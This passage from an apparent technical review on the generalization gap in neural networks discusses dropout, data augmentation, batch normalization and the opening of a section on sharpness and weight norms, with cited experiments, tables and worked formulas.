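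One theory attributes dropout's benefit to weaker correlations between units. *Weight Expansion* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2022) shows that dropout at a given rate multiplies the correlation between weight updates of different units by at most 1 minus the rate. Less correlated updates lead to less correlated weights. The paper measures this with a "weight volume" between 0 and 1, which is higher when weights are less correlated. In a 16-layer VGG convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, dropout raised the estimated volume from about 0.05 to 0.12. The proof covers a single step and treats dropout as noise that multiplies the update.

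Jin and colleagues also replaced dropout with noise designed to raise or reduce the weight volume. The noise that raised the volume lowered test loss much as dropout did, and the noise that reduced it raised test loss. This is better evidence than a correlation, although they kept only the volume-reducing runs in which the volume did fall.

*Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (Mori and Mignacco, 2025) analytically solves the training dynamics of a two-layer network that learns from labels produced by another fixed network, with random noise added. Without dropout, hidden units see the same examples at the same time and pick up similar errors, which add up in the output. Dropout makes these errors more independent, so they partly cancel. It also gives each unit fewer updates, which leaves its weights less aligned with the true pattern. In the paper's example, the benefit of more independent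 errors outweighed the harm from weaker alignment.

The network in this theory is trained on each example only once, so it has no fixed training set to memorize. The theory therefore describes test error and does not directly describe the gap between training and test accuracy.

### Where the smaller gap comes from

Comparing the two accuracies separately shows how much of a smaller gap is real improvement. Jin and colleagues trained VGG networks of 11 and 16 layers with and without dropout, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-32, which is ImageNet reduced to 32×32 pixels. The CIFAR runs lasted 140 epochs and the ImageNet-32 runs 100. In the 16-layer network, dropout acted at a rate of 0.3 in eight places and 0.1 in two more. Its results were:

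| Dataset | Weight decay | Training accuracy, without → with dropout | Test accuracy, without → with dropout | Gap in points, without → with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 99.33% → 88.13% | 84.35% → 84.01% | 14.98 → 4.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | 99.58% → 98.78% | 92.34% → 93.40% | 7.24 → 5.38 |
| CIFAR-100 | none | 99.12% → 63.98% | 48.67% → 51.88% | 50.45 → 12.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0005 | 98.89% → 91.33% | 69.80% → 69.70% | 29.09 → 21.63 |
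| ImageNet-32 | none | 99.53% → 59.49% | 31.16% → 39.08% | 68.37 → 20.41 |
| ImageNet-32 | 0.0005 | 99.32% → 48.49% | 37.32% → 42.66% | 62.00 → 5.83 |

In the first row, the gap shrank by 10.9 points only because the classifier fit the training images less well. Training accuracy fell by 11.2 points, and test accuracy fell by 0.3. In the second row, the gap shrank by only 1.9 points, but 1.1 points of that came from higher test accuracy. Ranking the two results by gap reduction would therefore favor the first, even though dropout improved the classifier only in the second.

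The 11-layer network had fewer dropout layers, and its training accuracy fell less in five of the six comparisons. Across both networks, the generalization gap shrank in all 12 comparisons and test accuracy rose in 10 of them. Lower training accuracy accounted for more than half of the reduction in the gap in 11 of the 12.

Some of the drop in training accuracy may come from measuring it with dropout on. Jin and colleagues' tables don't show whether dropout was off for that measurement. This doesn't affect the test accuracies.

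These figures suggest why dropout shrinks the generalization gap so consistently. It lowers training accuracy and often raises test accuracy, and both changes shrink the gap. Even when test accuracy doesn't rise, the fall in training accuracy is usually enough to shrink it. The gap would grow only if dropout lowered test accuracy by more than it lowered training accuracy. Test accuracy rises only if the gap shrinks by more than training accuracy falls.

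A given dropout rate also means much the same thing in different training setups, because the factor (1 − q)/q doesn't depend on the optimizer or the batch size, whereas the learning rate has to change with both. This probably helps dropout's score in a grid that mixes three optimizers and three batch sizes.

The 2019 grid looks more favorable to dropout than these tables do because nearly all its networks fit their training images, so a smaller gap had to come from higher test accuracy. The grid shows the effect of dropout on networks that can still fit their data and train for enough steps to do so. With a fixed number of epochs, as in the VGG runs, training may end before a network with heavy dropout has fit its data.

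### How much dropout

Jin and colleagues also trained the 16-layer network at four dropout rates and measured the loss gap:

| Dropout rate | (1 − q)/q | Loss gap, CIFAR-10 | Loss gap, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.86 | 3.75 |
| 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 2.14 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 1.07 |
| 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

The loss gap falls with each increase in the dropout rate, and the first 0.15 removes about 40% of it. The gap is smallest at 0.45, but that doesn't make 0.45 the best rate. Jin and colleagues stopped there because rates close to 1 reduce training accuracy so much that the network is useless, even though its gap is tiny.

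Dropout can also improve loss without improving accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 comparison without weight decay, dropout cut test loss from 0.89 to 0.60 but slightly lowered test accuracy. The network with dropout made about as many mistakes but was less confident in them. Reporting only the loss gap therefore tends to make dropout look more useful for classification than it is.

The larger grid in the same paper has 864 networks. It covers VGG networks on both CIFAR datasets and networks modelled on AlexNet on CIFAR-10, and combines dropout rates of 0, 0.15 and 0.3 with different learning rates, batch sizes, depths, widths, activation functions and weight decay. Jin and colleagues used it to test a complexity measure that includes weight volume. On CIFAR-10, the measure's mutual information with the dropout rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, was between 0.57 and 0.73, but its mutual information with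 the loss gap was only between 0.04 and 0.12. Other measures had even lower values for the gap. Weight volume is thus a good indicator of a network's dropout rate but a fairly poor indicator of how well it generalizes.

In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) measured test accuracy at dropout rates from 0 to 0.5, applied only to the last hidden layer, with 10 random starting points for each network. Convolutional networks trained with Adam did best at around 0.4 on MNIST and at 0.3 to 0.4 on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, their test accuracy rose with the dropout rate and then levelled off between 0.3 and 0.5. Fully connected networks did best at about 0.1 on MNIST, and their CIFAR-10 results were too noisy to identify a best rate.

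Most of these networks trained for longer at higher dropout rates. The convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 trained for 30 epochs without dropout and 10 more for each 0.1 increase in the rate, so those at 0.5 trained for 80. Burfitt and colleagues chose these lengths to match roughly when each network first reached its best training accuracy. This is a fair way to compare finished networks, but the benefit at 0.5 came with almost three times as much training. Their results don't include training accuracy, so they can't show how the generalization gap changed.

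### Data augmentation leaves less for dropout to do

Dropout and data augmentation both keep a network from training on the same input twice. Augmentation uses knowledge about images, such as that a mirrored cat is still a cat, while dropout removes unit outputs at random. In *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization*, Hernández-García and König (2018) argue that dropout is in effect a naive form of augmentation, and that augmentation based on knowledge about images can make it unnecessary.

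They trained three types of network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with and without weight decay and dropout, at three levels of augmentation. Light augmentation mirrored the images and shifted them by up to 10%. The heavier version also rotated, stretched and sheared them and changed their contrast and brightness.

Most of their comparisons switch weight decay and dropout on together, so they can't isolate dropout. For a wide residual network with 36.5 million weights, however, they also report results with dropout alone. The table gives its test accuracy, always without weight decay:

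| Augmentation | CIFAR-10, no dropout | CIFAR-10, dropout | CIFAR-100, no dropout | CIFAR-100, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.56% | 91.47% | 68.16% | 71.31% |
| Light | 94.71% | 94.76% | 77.08% | 77.42% |
| Heavier | 95.47% | 95.58% | 77.30% | 77.47% |

On unaltered images, dropout adds 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on CIFAR-100. With light augmentation, dropout's gains shrink to 0.05 and 0.3 points, which are probably within the variation between runs. Light augmentation without dropout adds 5.2 and 8.9 points.

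If anything, the setup favored dropout, because Hernández-García and König kept the original papers' learning rates, training lengths and other settings, which had been chosen for networks with weight decay and dropout. Retuning might have further improved the networks without dropout. However, they didn't tune the dropout rate for each level of augmentation, so a different rate could have done a little better with augmented images.

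The residual network's results don't hold for every design. In a smaller all-convolutional network with batch normalization and no weight decay, dropout lowered CIFAR-10 test accuracy by 6.5 points without augmentation and by 16 points with light augmentation. Dropout helped the same network without batch normalization, both with and without augmentation, so the loss seems to come from combining the two methods.

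The 2019 grid used no data augmentation, the setting where dropout helps most. Its near-perfect score for dropout is therefore a poor guide to how dropout performs in ordinary training with crops and flips, which already prevent much of the overfitting that dropout could.

### Which layers, and when

The effect of dropout can depend on which layers receive it, even when the average rate is the same. Fernandez Sarmiento trained fully connected networks with six hidden layers on CIFAR-10, applying a dropout rate of 0.2 to three consecutive layers and none to the other three, so the average rate was always 0.1. Moving the dropout from the first three layers to the last three raised the final test loss from 1.82 to 3.62 and lowered test accuracy from 43.1% to 39.5%.

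Early dropout may work better because noise added near the input passes through more layers than noise added near the output. Compared with a uniform rate of 0.1, a dropout rate of 0.3 in the first two layers lowered the final test loss by 23% and raised accuracy by 1.1 points, averaged over 25 runs. Small vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, gained about 0.7 points on both CIFAR datasets from similar changes. These gains are probably slightly overstated because Fernandez Sarmiento chose the CIFAR dropout patterns by their test loss. The fully connected networks were also far less accurate than a convolutional network.

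In *Dropout Reduces Underfitting* (2023), Zhuang Liu and colleagues applied dropout only during the first part of training. Networks that were too small to fit their data well ended with a lower training loss this way than without dropout. They found that early in training, dropout made the gradients of different batches point in more similar directions, closer to the gradient over the full dataset. They also tried the reverse for networks that overfit, switching dropout on only later in training.

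Early dropout is an exception to the pattern in the VGG tables because it improves the fit to the training images. Dropout therefore usually lowers training accuracy partly because it stays on until the end of training, when the network would otherwise fit the last difficult images.

### When dropout is likely to help

Dropout should help most when a network can easily memorize its training set, which generally means few images, a large network, long training and little augmentation. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

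The effect of dropout and weight decay depends on the amount of training data, but not linearly. Hernández-García and König trained the wide residual network on random subsets of CIFAR-10, without augmentation. Together, weight decay and dropout raised test accuracy by 1.9 points with all 50,000 images and by 10.3 points with 5,000, but lowered it by 5.2 points with 500. At a batch size of 128, an epoch on 500 images has only four steps, so that network probably hadn't trained long enough to benefit. With light augmentation, the two regularizers lowered accuracy by 3.2 points on 5,000 images, so a small dataset isn't a sufficient reason to use them.

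At the other extreme, the same pair of regularizers lowered the network's accuracy on 1.3 million unaugmented ImageNet images from 61.3% to 54.7% in a run of only 20 epochs. A network trained on each image so few times has less opportunity to memorize, and the slower learning under dropout reduces its accuracy more than it would in a longer run.

The case for more dropout in larger networks is stronger in theory than in experiments. In Mori and Mignacco's theory, the best dropout rate rises with the number of hidden units because more units can pick up the same errors. But Hernández-García and König found that a setting tuned for one network can fail on a slightly bigger one. Adding three layers to their all-convolutional network, trained with light augmentation, lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 93.3% to 85.0% when it used weight decay and dropout. Without them, the deeper network was slightly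 better than the original. A larger network may need dropout more, but the rate needs to be retuned.

On a fixed dataset, dropout helps more when training is long, because overfitting continues after test loss reaches its minimum. In Fernandez Sarmiento's main CIFAR-10 comparison, test loss rose by 32% from its lowest point to the end of training with uniform dropout, but by only 4% with the same amount concentrated in the first two layers. Dropout matters less with well-timed early stopping, which would have avoided much of that rise. At each run's lowest test loss, the two patterns differed by only about 2%.

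Noisy labels are a further reason to use dropout. Mori and Mignacco give a formula for the best dropout rate at the start of training. When a network with two hidden units learns from a network with one, at a learning rate of 1, the best dropout rate is about 9% with clean labels and about 66% when the label noise has a variance of 1. At a learning rate of 0.5, dropout helps only if the noise variance exceeds about 0.24. At the best learning rate, the best dropout rate at this stage is zero.

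In the same theory, heavy dropout can be harmful later in training. The hidden units normally all learn the same mixture of patterns at first, and then each specializes in a different one. Above a critical dropout rate, they never specialize. With moderate label noise, the best constant rate is therefore higher for a short run than for a long one. This is compatible with the evidence from CIFAR-10, because a longer run gives the theoretical network new examples, whereas a longer run on CIFAR-10 repeats the same 50,000 images.

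## Batch normalization

Batch normalization usually raises test accuracy, but it is less directly related to the generalization gap than the other three hyperparameters are. It makes networks easier to train, so it often raises training accuracy too, and the gap can grow or shrink. When networks with and without batch normalization both fit their training images almost perfectly, the normalized one tends to have the smaller gap. In one such comparison on CIFAR-10, the gap was 14 points with batch normalization and 21 without, but the normalized network trained at ten times the learning rate, which can shrink the gap by itself.

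### The algorithm

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalization in 2015. Take one unit of the network, and let x_1 to x_B be its inputs for the B images in the batch. During training, the standard version, as in *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026), computes

μ = (1/B) × Σ x_i

σ² = (1/B) × Σ (x_i − μ)²

y_i = γ × (x_i − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

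The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β, so it can still give the signal whatever mean and spread suit the task.

Suppose four images give a unit the inputs 1, 3, 5 and 7. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2.24, so the normalized values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the fourth image gives 15 instead of 7, the mean rises to 6 and the standard deviation to 5.39. The third image's normalized value then falls from 0.45 to −0.19, although its input is still 5.

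In a convolutional layer, all positions of a channel share one mean and one standard deviation. With a batch of 128 images and a 32×32 channel, each statistic comes from 131,072 values.

At test time, the output for an image should not depend on which other images happen to be in the batch. The software therefore keeps running averages during training,

μ_run ← (1 − α) × μ_run + α × μ

and likewise for the variance, with α typically 0.1 or 0.01. The trained network uses these stored values in place of μ and σ².

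With fixed statistics, batch normalization only multiplies each signal by one constant and adds another. The layer before it could do the same with different weights and biases, so an ordinary network of the same shape can compute the same function as a trained network with batch normalization. Any difference in the generalization gap must therefore come from how training finds the weights.

### Easier training at higher learning rates

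Ioffe and Szegedy thought that batch normalization worked by keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs stable while the earlier layers changed. In 2018, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested this by injecting noise after the normalization layers, which shifted the distributions again. Performance did not noticeably suffer, according to *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (Potgieter, Mouton and Davel, 2025). Santurkar and colleagues argued instead that batch normalization smooths the loss, so that the gradient at one point remains a good approximation nearby.

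The smoothing account is disputed. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (Doan, Gu and Alouani, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis of the loss's curvature, which found that batch normalization does not necessarily smooth the loss.

Nils Bjorck and colleagues showed in 2018 that without batch normalization, a few activations in the deeper layers grow uncontrollably during training. Batch normalization prevents this, which allows higher learning rates. Ioffe and Szegedy reported needing up to 14 times fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy.

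Batch normalization allows higher learning rates, which tend to go with a smaller generalization gap as long as the network still fits its training images. Bjorck et al. trained a deep residual network with and without batch normalization, and the two versions had comparable test accuracy at the same very low learning rate. The normalized network did better at higher rates, where the unnormalized one diverged. This suggests that much of the generalization benefit comes from the higher learning rates that batch normalization allows.

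### Noise from the batch statistics

Batch normalization adds noise to training because each image's output depends on the other images in its randomly drawn batch. If the inputs to a unit are independent with standard deviation σ, the mean of a batch of size B differs from the true mean by about σ/√B. If the inputs are also normally distributed, the batch standard deviation has a relative error of about 1/√(2B).

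| Batch size | Typical error of the mean, as a share of σ | Typical error of the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 35% | 25% |
| 32 | 18% | 13% |
| 128 | 9% | 6% |
| 4,096 | 1.6% | 1.1% |

These figures apply to fully connected layers. Convolutional layers also average over positions, which lowers the noise. The reduction is smaller than it would be if the positions were independent, because neighbouring positions have similar values.

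The noise works somewhat like mild dropout, since the network never gets the same signal twice for one image. In 2018, Ping Luo and colleagues analyzed a single-layer network and found that batch normalization acts like normalization with fixed statistics plus a penalty on γ, and that the penalty weakens in proportion to the batch size.

### Weights whose scale no longer matters

If every weight leading into a normalized unit doubles, the unit's inputs double, and so do their mean and standard deviation. The normalized output stays the same (apart from the effect of ε), so it depends only on the direction of the weights.

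Dannemann and Junike (2025), in *Batch normalization does not improve initialization*, refute a lemma by Santurkar's group that batch normalization gives training a better starting point. Their counterexample can be checked by hand. A single linear unit with two weights is fitted to three data points. Without batch normalization, the best weights are exactly (1, 3). With batch normalization, and with γ = 1 and β = 0, they are (5, 3) or any positive multiple of (5, 3). If the lemma were right, a network that started at (1, 3) would also be at an optimum with batch normalization, but it is not. The refutation does not affect the group's other results on smoothness.

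The length of the weights still affects training. If doubling the weights leaves the output unchanged, the loss changes half as fast with each weight, so the gradient halves. A step half as long on weights twice as long turns their direction by only a quarter as much. The effective learning rate is therefore

η / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Since the loss doesn't change along w itself, the gradient is at right angles to w, and every plain gradient step makes the weights a little longer. Without weight decay, the effective rate keeps falling even if η stays the same.

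Weight decay counteracts this. Let d be its strength, so that each step also multiplies the weights by 1 − ηd. With gradient g, the squared length changes to

‖w_new‖² = (1 − ηd)² ‖w‖² + η² ‖g‖²

The length settles when the shrinkage balances the growth, which happens when η²‖g‖² is about 2ηd‖w‖². The weights then turn by an angle of

η‖g‖ / ‖w‖ ≈ √(2ηd)

per step. With η = 0.1 and d = 0.0005, this is 0.01 radians, or a little over half a degree. The strength of weight decay and the learning rate enter this formula in the same way, so doubling either has the same long-run effect on how fast the direction changes.

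In normalized layers, weight decay mostly controls the effective learning rate. This may partly explain why stronger weight decay went with a smaller generalization gap in 87% of pairs in the 2019 grid, where every network has batch normalization. In layers without normalization, usually including the last one, weight decay still acts as an ordinary penalty on the weights.

### Why the gap can move either way

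Batch normalization often raises both training and test accuracy, so its effect on the generalization gap depends on which rises more. If it raises training accuracy from 90% to 100% and test accuracy from 80% to 85%, the classifier is better even though the gap has grown from 10 to 15 points. Dropout usually shrinks the gap by lowering training accuracy and raising test accuracy.

Requiring every network to reach the same training loss removes this problem but creates another. The 2019 researchers used batch normalization in every network because they found it crucial for reaching the target loss. Had they left it out of half the networks, many of those would have missed the target, and the ones that reached it would mostly have had other favorable settings. Comparing these with the full set of normalized networks would have made batch normalization look less useful than it is.

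The learning rate also complicates comparisons between networks with and without batch normalization. At one shared rate, either network may perform far below its best. Tuning the rate for each network, as researchers would in practice, makes the comparison fairer but mixes the effect of normalization with that of the rate. Both methods are valid, but the first measures the effect of normalization at a fixed rate, while the second compares the networks at their best rates.

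### Networks with and without it

DEMOGEN would allow a comparison of networks with and without batch normalization, because 108 of its 216 plain convolutional networks have it and the other 108 do not, with everything else matched. Jiang and colleagues report accuracies and gaps only as ranges over all 216 networks, so a reader would have to compute the comparison from the released networks. It would also need their training accuracies, because many DEMOGEN networks fit their training images poorly. It would cover only one initial learning rate, 0.01, which all the plain networks shared.

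In the PGDL competition, Jiang and colleagues describe Task 5 as identical to Task 4 but without batch normalization. The networks have four or six convolutional layers and train for up to 3,000 epochs on a subset of CINIC-10, a dataset of small images in 10 classes. No averages by condition are available here either, but Mouton lists the range of test accuracy for each task:

| Task | Batch normalization | Networks | Test accuracy | Approximate gap |
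|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | yes | 96 | 53.85% to 67.87% | 32 to 46 points |
| 5 | no | 64 | 25.33% to 66.71% | 33 to 75 points |

The best networks with and without batch normalization differ by about 1 point in test accuracy, while the worst differ by more than 28. Since all the networks reach at least 99% training accuracy, almost all of the difference is in the generalization gap. Batch normalization seems to have had little effect with good settings but a large effect with bad ones. However, the ranges depend on a few extreme networks, and the two sets contain different numbers of networks, so they do not match one to one.

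These tasks also show that shallow networks can fit their training images without batch normalization if they train long enough. Task 5 has 64 networks, which equals the number of combinations in the organizers' list.

Potgieter and colleagues compared finished networks more carefully, with four random starting points for each condition and hyperparameters chosen by a search on held-out images:

| Network and dataset | Batch normalization | Learning rate | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) |
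|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | yes | 0.001 | 99.99% | 85.99% | 14.00 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | no | 0.0001 | 99.98% | 79.44% | 20.55 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | yes | 0.01 | 100% | 99.20% | 0.80 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | no | 0.01 | 100% | 99.15% | 0.85 |

On CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 6.6 points higher with batch normalization than without it. This difference is several times the variation between initializations, which was 0.3 points with batch normalization and 1.1 without. Training accuracy was practically the same, so the whole improvement comes from a smaller generalization gap. On MNIST, the difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

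The VGG result doesn't isolate the effect of batch normalization, because the search chose a learning rate ten times higher for the normalized networks. It measures the combined gain from adding batch normalization and retuning. Potgieter and colleagues also looked inside the networks for a cause, and concluded that the share of inactive units was not an important factor but that activations in normalized networks tended to group images of the same class more cleanly. This grouping could be a cause of the smaller gap or just another sign of it.

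*Geometry, Not Statistics* (2026) instead used identical settings to compare a small network with and without batch normalization. The network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers and was trained on CIFAR-10 for 25 epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.01, with random crops and flips. Over three runs, test accuracy averaged 80.76% with batch normalization and 77.28% without. There are no training accuracies for these runs, so the generalization gaps are unknown. With only 25 epochs of training, the normalized network may have scored higher simply because it learned faster. The paper presents the experiment as a study of training dynamics, not as evidence of an accuracy advantage.

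In *Dropout vs. batch normalization*, Garbin, Zhu and Marques (2020) likewise found that batch normalization improved the accuracy of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The comparisons agree fairly well on test accuracy, but only those with near-perfect training accuracy are informative about the generalization gap.

### Fitting wrong labels

Faster fitting is a disadvantage when some of the training labels are wrong. Doan and colleagues trained five types of network on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with some labels changed at random. Networks with batch normalization fitted more of the wrong labels and did so sooner. This held when they compared networks after the same number of steps or at the same test loss, so the normalized networks were not just further along in training.

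A short calculation explains why. Consider a unit whose input h goes through batch normalization and then into a class score with weight a. Without normalization, a change in h changes the score by a times as much. With it, the factor is a × γ/σ. This factor counts twice in each training step, once in the size of the gradient and again when the changed input alters the score. If one unusual image is the only one that the network still gets wrong, a step improves its score faster by

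(γ/σ)² × κ²

where κ is at most 1 and allows for the image's own influence on the batch statistics. With γ/σ = 2 and κ close to 1, the network learns the image about four times as fast.

Doan and colleagues argue that γ/σ tends to grow when a network has to fit unusual images. Those images increase γ, but σ depends mostly on the ordinary images. In a batch of 256, an image three standard deviations from the mean contributes only 3.5% of the variance. When the researchers added a penalty on γ/σ, the share of wrong labels that a network memorized fell from 100% to almost none, while accuracy on correctly labelled images stayed close to 100%.

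By their formula, small batches should also weaken this kind of memorization, although the formula covers only one unit and one step. If the unusual image has little in common with the rest of its batch, κ is about 1 − (1 + t²)/B, where B is the batch size and t is the image's distance from the batch mean in standard deviations. For t = 3, κ² is 0.92 with a batch of 256 but only 0.47 with a batch of 32, because an image in a smaller batch has more effect on the statistics that normalize it.

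Batch normalization can therefore widen the generalization gap on data with many wrong or unusual labels, by raising training accuracy on images from which the network learns nothing general. The experiments mainly measure how well networks fit the altered images, so it is unclear how much the gap widens.

### Normalization as a limit on capacity

Than (2025), in *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks*, theorizes that normalization shrinks the generalization gap by limiting a network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. A network with a huge constant can change its answer after a tiny change to the image, which leaves it room to fit every training image separately.

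A layer's constant limits how much the layer can magnify a change in its input. In a network without normalization, these constants multiply, so ten layers that each magnify changes threefold could together magnify them 3^10 = 59,049 times. A normalization layer divides its input by σ. If σ is large in every normalization layer, each division lowers the network's constant, and the total reduction grows exponentially with the number of these layers. Than proves this for fully connected networks and combines it with a new bound on the generalization gap that depends on how strongly the network magnifies changes near the data. The same reduction makes the loss smoother, so the argument covers both easier training and better generalization.

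The argument has three weak points:

- It compares networks with the same weights, although training produces different weights with and without normalization. Doubling the weights before a normalization layer doubles σ and leaves the network's output unchanged, so a large σ does not by itself mean a more limited network.
- It leaves out γ, which can undo the division. Doan and colleagues found γ/σ above 1 in a wide range of trained networks, and such layers magnify changes.
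- At test time, an unnormalized network with suitable weights computes exactly the same function as a normalized one and has the same Lipschitz constant. Normalization can only make some functions easier for training to reach.

The work is mathematical and has no experiments section. It doesn't test whether the variances inside trained image classifiers are as large as the theory assumes, or whether the generalization gap follows the bound when researchers add or remove normalization layers. It treats the normalization statistics as fixed, so it leaves out the noise from batches. Its account of the gap also doesn't include the learning rate.

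### Small batches and ghost batch normalization

Batch normalization adds a second way for batch size to affect the generalization gap, through noise in the batch statistics. When the batch grows, a higher learning rate can restore the gradient noise, which depends on η/B, but not the noise in the batch statistics, which depends only on B. In the 2019 grid, where every network uses batch normalization, the batch mean has about twice as much error with a batch of 32 as with a batch of 128. This noise may therefore partly explain the smaller gaps at small batch sizes.

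Batch normalization works poorly with very small batches. In a fully connected layer with a batch of one image, the input equals the batch mean, so the output is β for every image. With two images, the normalized values are always 1 and −1 unless the inputs are equal, so the layer preserves only their order. Somewhat larger batches still cause a mismatch, because the network trains with noisy batch statistics and then runs with the stored averages. According to *Spooky Action at a Distance* (2025), earlier researchers attributed poor results with small batches to this mismatch. The claim that smaller batches generalize better therefore holds only down to some batch size in networks with batch normalization.

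Large batches, by contrast, have too little noise. Hoffer and colleagues used ghost batch normalization to reduce the large-batch penalty. It splits the batch into smaller "ghost" batches and normalizes each with its own statistics. For example, a batch of 4,096 images becomes 32 ghost batches of 128. The optimizer still takes one step using the gradient averaged over all 4,096 images, so the number of steps stays the same.

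Hoffer and colleagues update the running averages as if the ghost batches had arrived one after another. After K ghost batches, the old average keeps a weight of (1 − α)^K, which is about 3% for α = 0.1 and K = 32. If the software averaged the 32 means and made a single update, the old average would keep a weight of 90%, and the stored statistics would lag behind the network's changing weights. They found that the usual method, which weights all parts of the batch equally, gave worse generalization. For testing, they used statistics from the full batch.

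Hoffer and colleagues found that ghost batch normalization added 1 to 3 points of validation accuracy to the deeper networks and almost nothing to the shallower ones, perhaps because deeper networks have more layers to normalize.

Many people use ghost batches unintentionally. When training runs on several processors, each one often normalizes only its own share of the batch to reduce communication. Two experiments with the same total batch size can therefore have different normalization noise, and reporting only the total hides this difference.

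### Dropout and the variance shift

Dropout and batch normalization can interfere with each other because both behave differently in training and at test time. Xiang Li and colleagues named the problem "variance shift" in 2018. Take an activation a with mean 0 and variance v, and let dropout keep it with probability q and divide it by q. Its mean stays 0, but its variance during training is

q × (v/q²) = v/q

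At q = 0.5, the variance during training is 2v. At test time, dropout is off and the variance is v. A batch normalization layer after the dropout has stored 2v as its running variance, so it divides by √(2v) when it should divide by √v. Its outputs are therefore 71% as large as they were in training, and the next layer gets inputs on a scale it was not trained on.

The shift is larger when the mean m is not 0, as after a ReLU. The training variance is then v/q + m²(1 − q)/q. If m equals the standard deviation and q = 0.5, the training variance is 3v.

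A layer of weights usually sits between the dropout and the batch normalization, so the shift depends on how the activations vary together. If 100 independent activations with mean 0 enter the sum with equal weights, dropout at q = 0.5 still doubles its variance. If all 100 rise and fall together, dropout adds just 1% to the variance, because the variance of the sum grows with the square of the number of activations, while the dropout noise grows only in proportion to that number. The harm from the same dropout rate can therefore range from serious to almost none, depending on the network.

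Variance shift also affects how researchers should measure the generalization gap. It lowers test accuracy but not the training accuracy recorded during training, which is computed with batch statistics and active dropout. The gap therefore looks larger than the network's real tendency to overfit. Running the finished network over the training images makes both figures use the stored statistics, and may show that training accuracy has dropped as well.

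The simplest remedy is to place dropout after the last batch normalization layer, so that the stored variances don't include dropout noise. Garbin and colleagues report that Li's group recommended this order with a small dropout rate. They also cite Luo's group, which found that dropout after batch normalization helps with batches of 256 or more, at a rate of about 0.125. This fits the noise calculation, since batch normalization adds less noise with larger batches, leaving more for dropout to add.

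Results on combining dropout with batch normalization are mixed. Garbin and colleagues found that dropout lowered accuracy in their convolutional networks, and they advise people with little time for experiments to use batch normalization alone. Variance shift could also explain why dropout lowered the accuracy of Hernández-García and König's all-convolutional network by up to 16 points with batch normalization but raised it without. Yet in the 2019 grid, where every network had batch normalization, more dropout went with a smaller generalization gap in 98% of pairs at nearly equal training accuracy. The combination can work, but a dropout rate that suits an unnormalized network may be too high after batch normalization is added.

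## Sharpness, weight norms and margins as explanations

Hyperparameters affect the generalization gap through the trained weights, so researchers have looked for a property of those weights that changes with the gap, whichever hyperparameter is varied. The main candidates are sharpness, the size of the weights, and the margin by which the network classifies its training images correctly. None of them works for every hyperparameter. In the 2019 grid, the best sharpness measure follows the gap well when the learning rate or batch size changes, but barely when dropout does. When dropout changes, most measures of weight size move in the opposite direction to the gap.

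### Sharpness

Let w be the trained weights and v a small change to them. Near a minimum, the training loss L is approximately

L(w + v) ≈ L(w) + ½ vᵀHv

where H is the Hessian. As with the stability limit, sharpness usually means its largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss rises fastest. If it is 100, moving the weights by 0.1 in that direction raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. If it is 1, the same move raises the loss by 0.005.

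The usual argument for flat solutions is that the test loss has nearly the same shape as the training loss but a slightly different minimum. If the minimum shifts by a distance d along a direction with curvature λ, the trained network's test loss is ½λd² above its minimum, so the same shift raises the test loss more for a sharper solution. This assumes that the shift is about as large in sharp directions as in flat ones. In simple statistical models, the shift is smaller in sharp directions, because the loss is sharp in the directions that the data determine well.

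A theorem gives flatness some further support. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training images,

test error with noise ≤ training error with noise + √((‖w‖²/(4σ²) + log(m/δ) + 10) / (m − 1))

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. A flat solution tolerates a larger σ before its training error rises, which makes the last term smaller. But the bound is far too loose to be useful for ordinary networks. With 50,000 training images, the last term is below 1 only if ‖w‖ is less than about 447σ. Noise on a million weights has a length of about 1,000σ, so the network would have to keep working under noise more than twice as long as its own weight vector.

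Jiang and colleagues therefore used the ingredients of such bounds as complexity measures and checked only whether they rank networks correctly. To measure worst-case sharpness, they searched for the largest α such that changing each weight by up to α never pushes the training error above 10%. The measure is 1/α², so a network that tolerates only small changes gets a high value. A relative version lets each weight change by up to α′ times its own size, plus 0.001, and uses 1/α′².

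### Weight norms and margins

Theories based on norms expect a network with smaller weights to have a smaller gap, because it has less freedom to fit each training image separately. There are several ways to measure the size of the weights:

- **Sum of squared weights:** Σ w_i².
- **Distance from initialization:** Σ (w_i − w_i⁰)², where w_i⁰ is the random starting value of weight i.
- **Product of spectral norms:** Π ‖W_l‖₂², where ‖W_l‖₂ is the largest factor by which layer l can stretch a signal.
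- **Path norm:** Σ_paths Π w_e². For each path from an input to an output, multiply the squares of the weights w_e along it, then add up all the paths.

The margin depends on the network's outputs. If f_j(x) is the score for class j and y is the correct class, the margin of image x is

γ(x) = f_y(x) − max_{j≠y} f_j(x)

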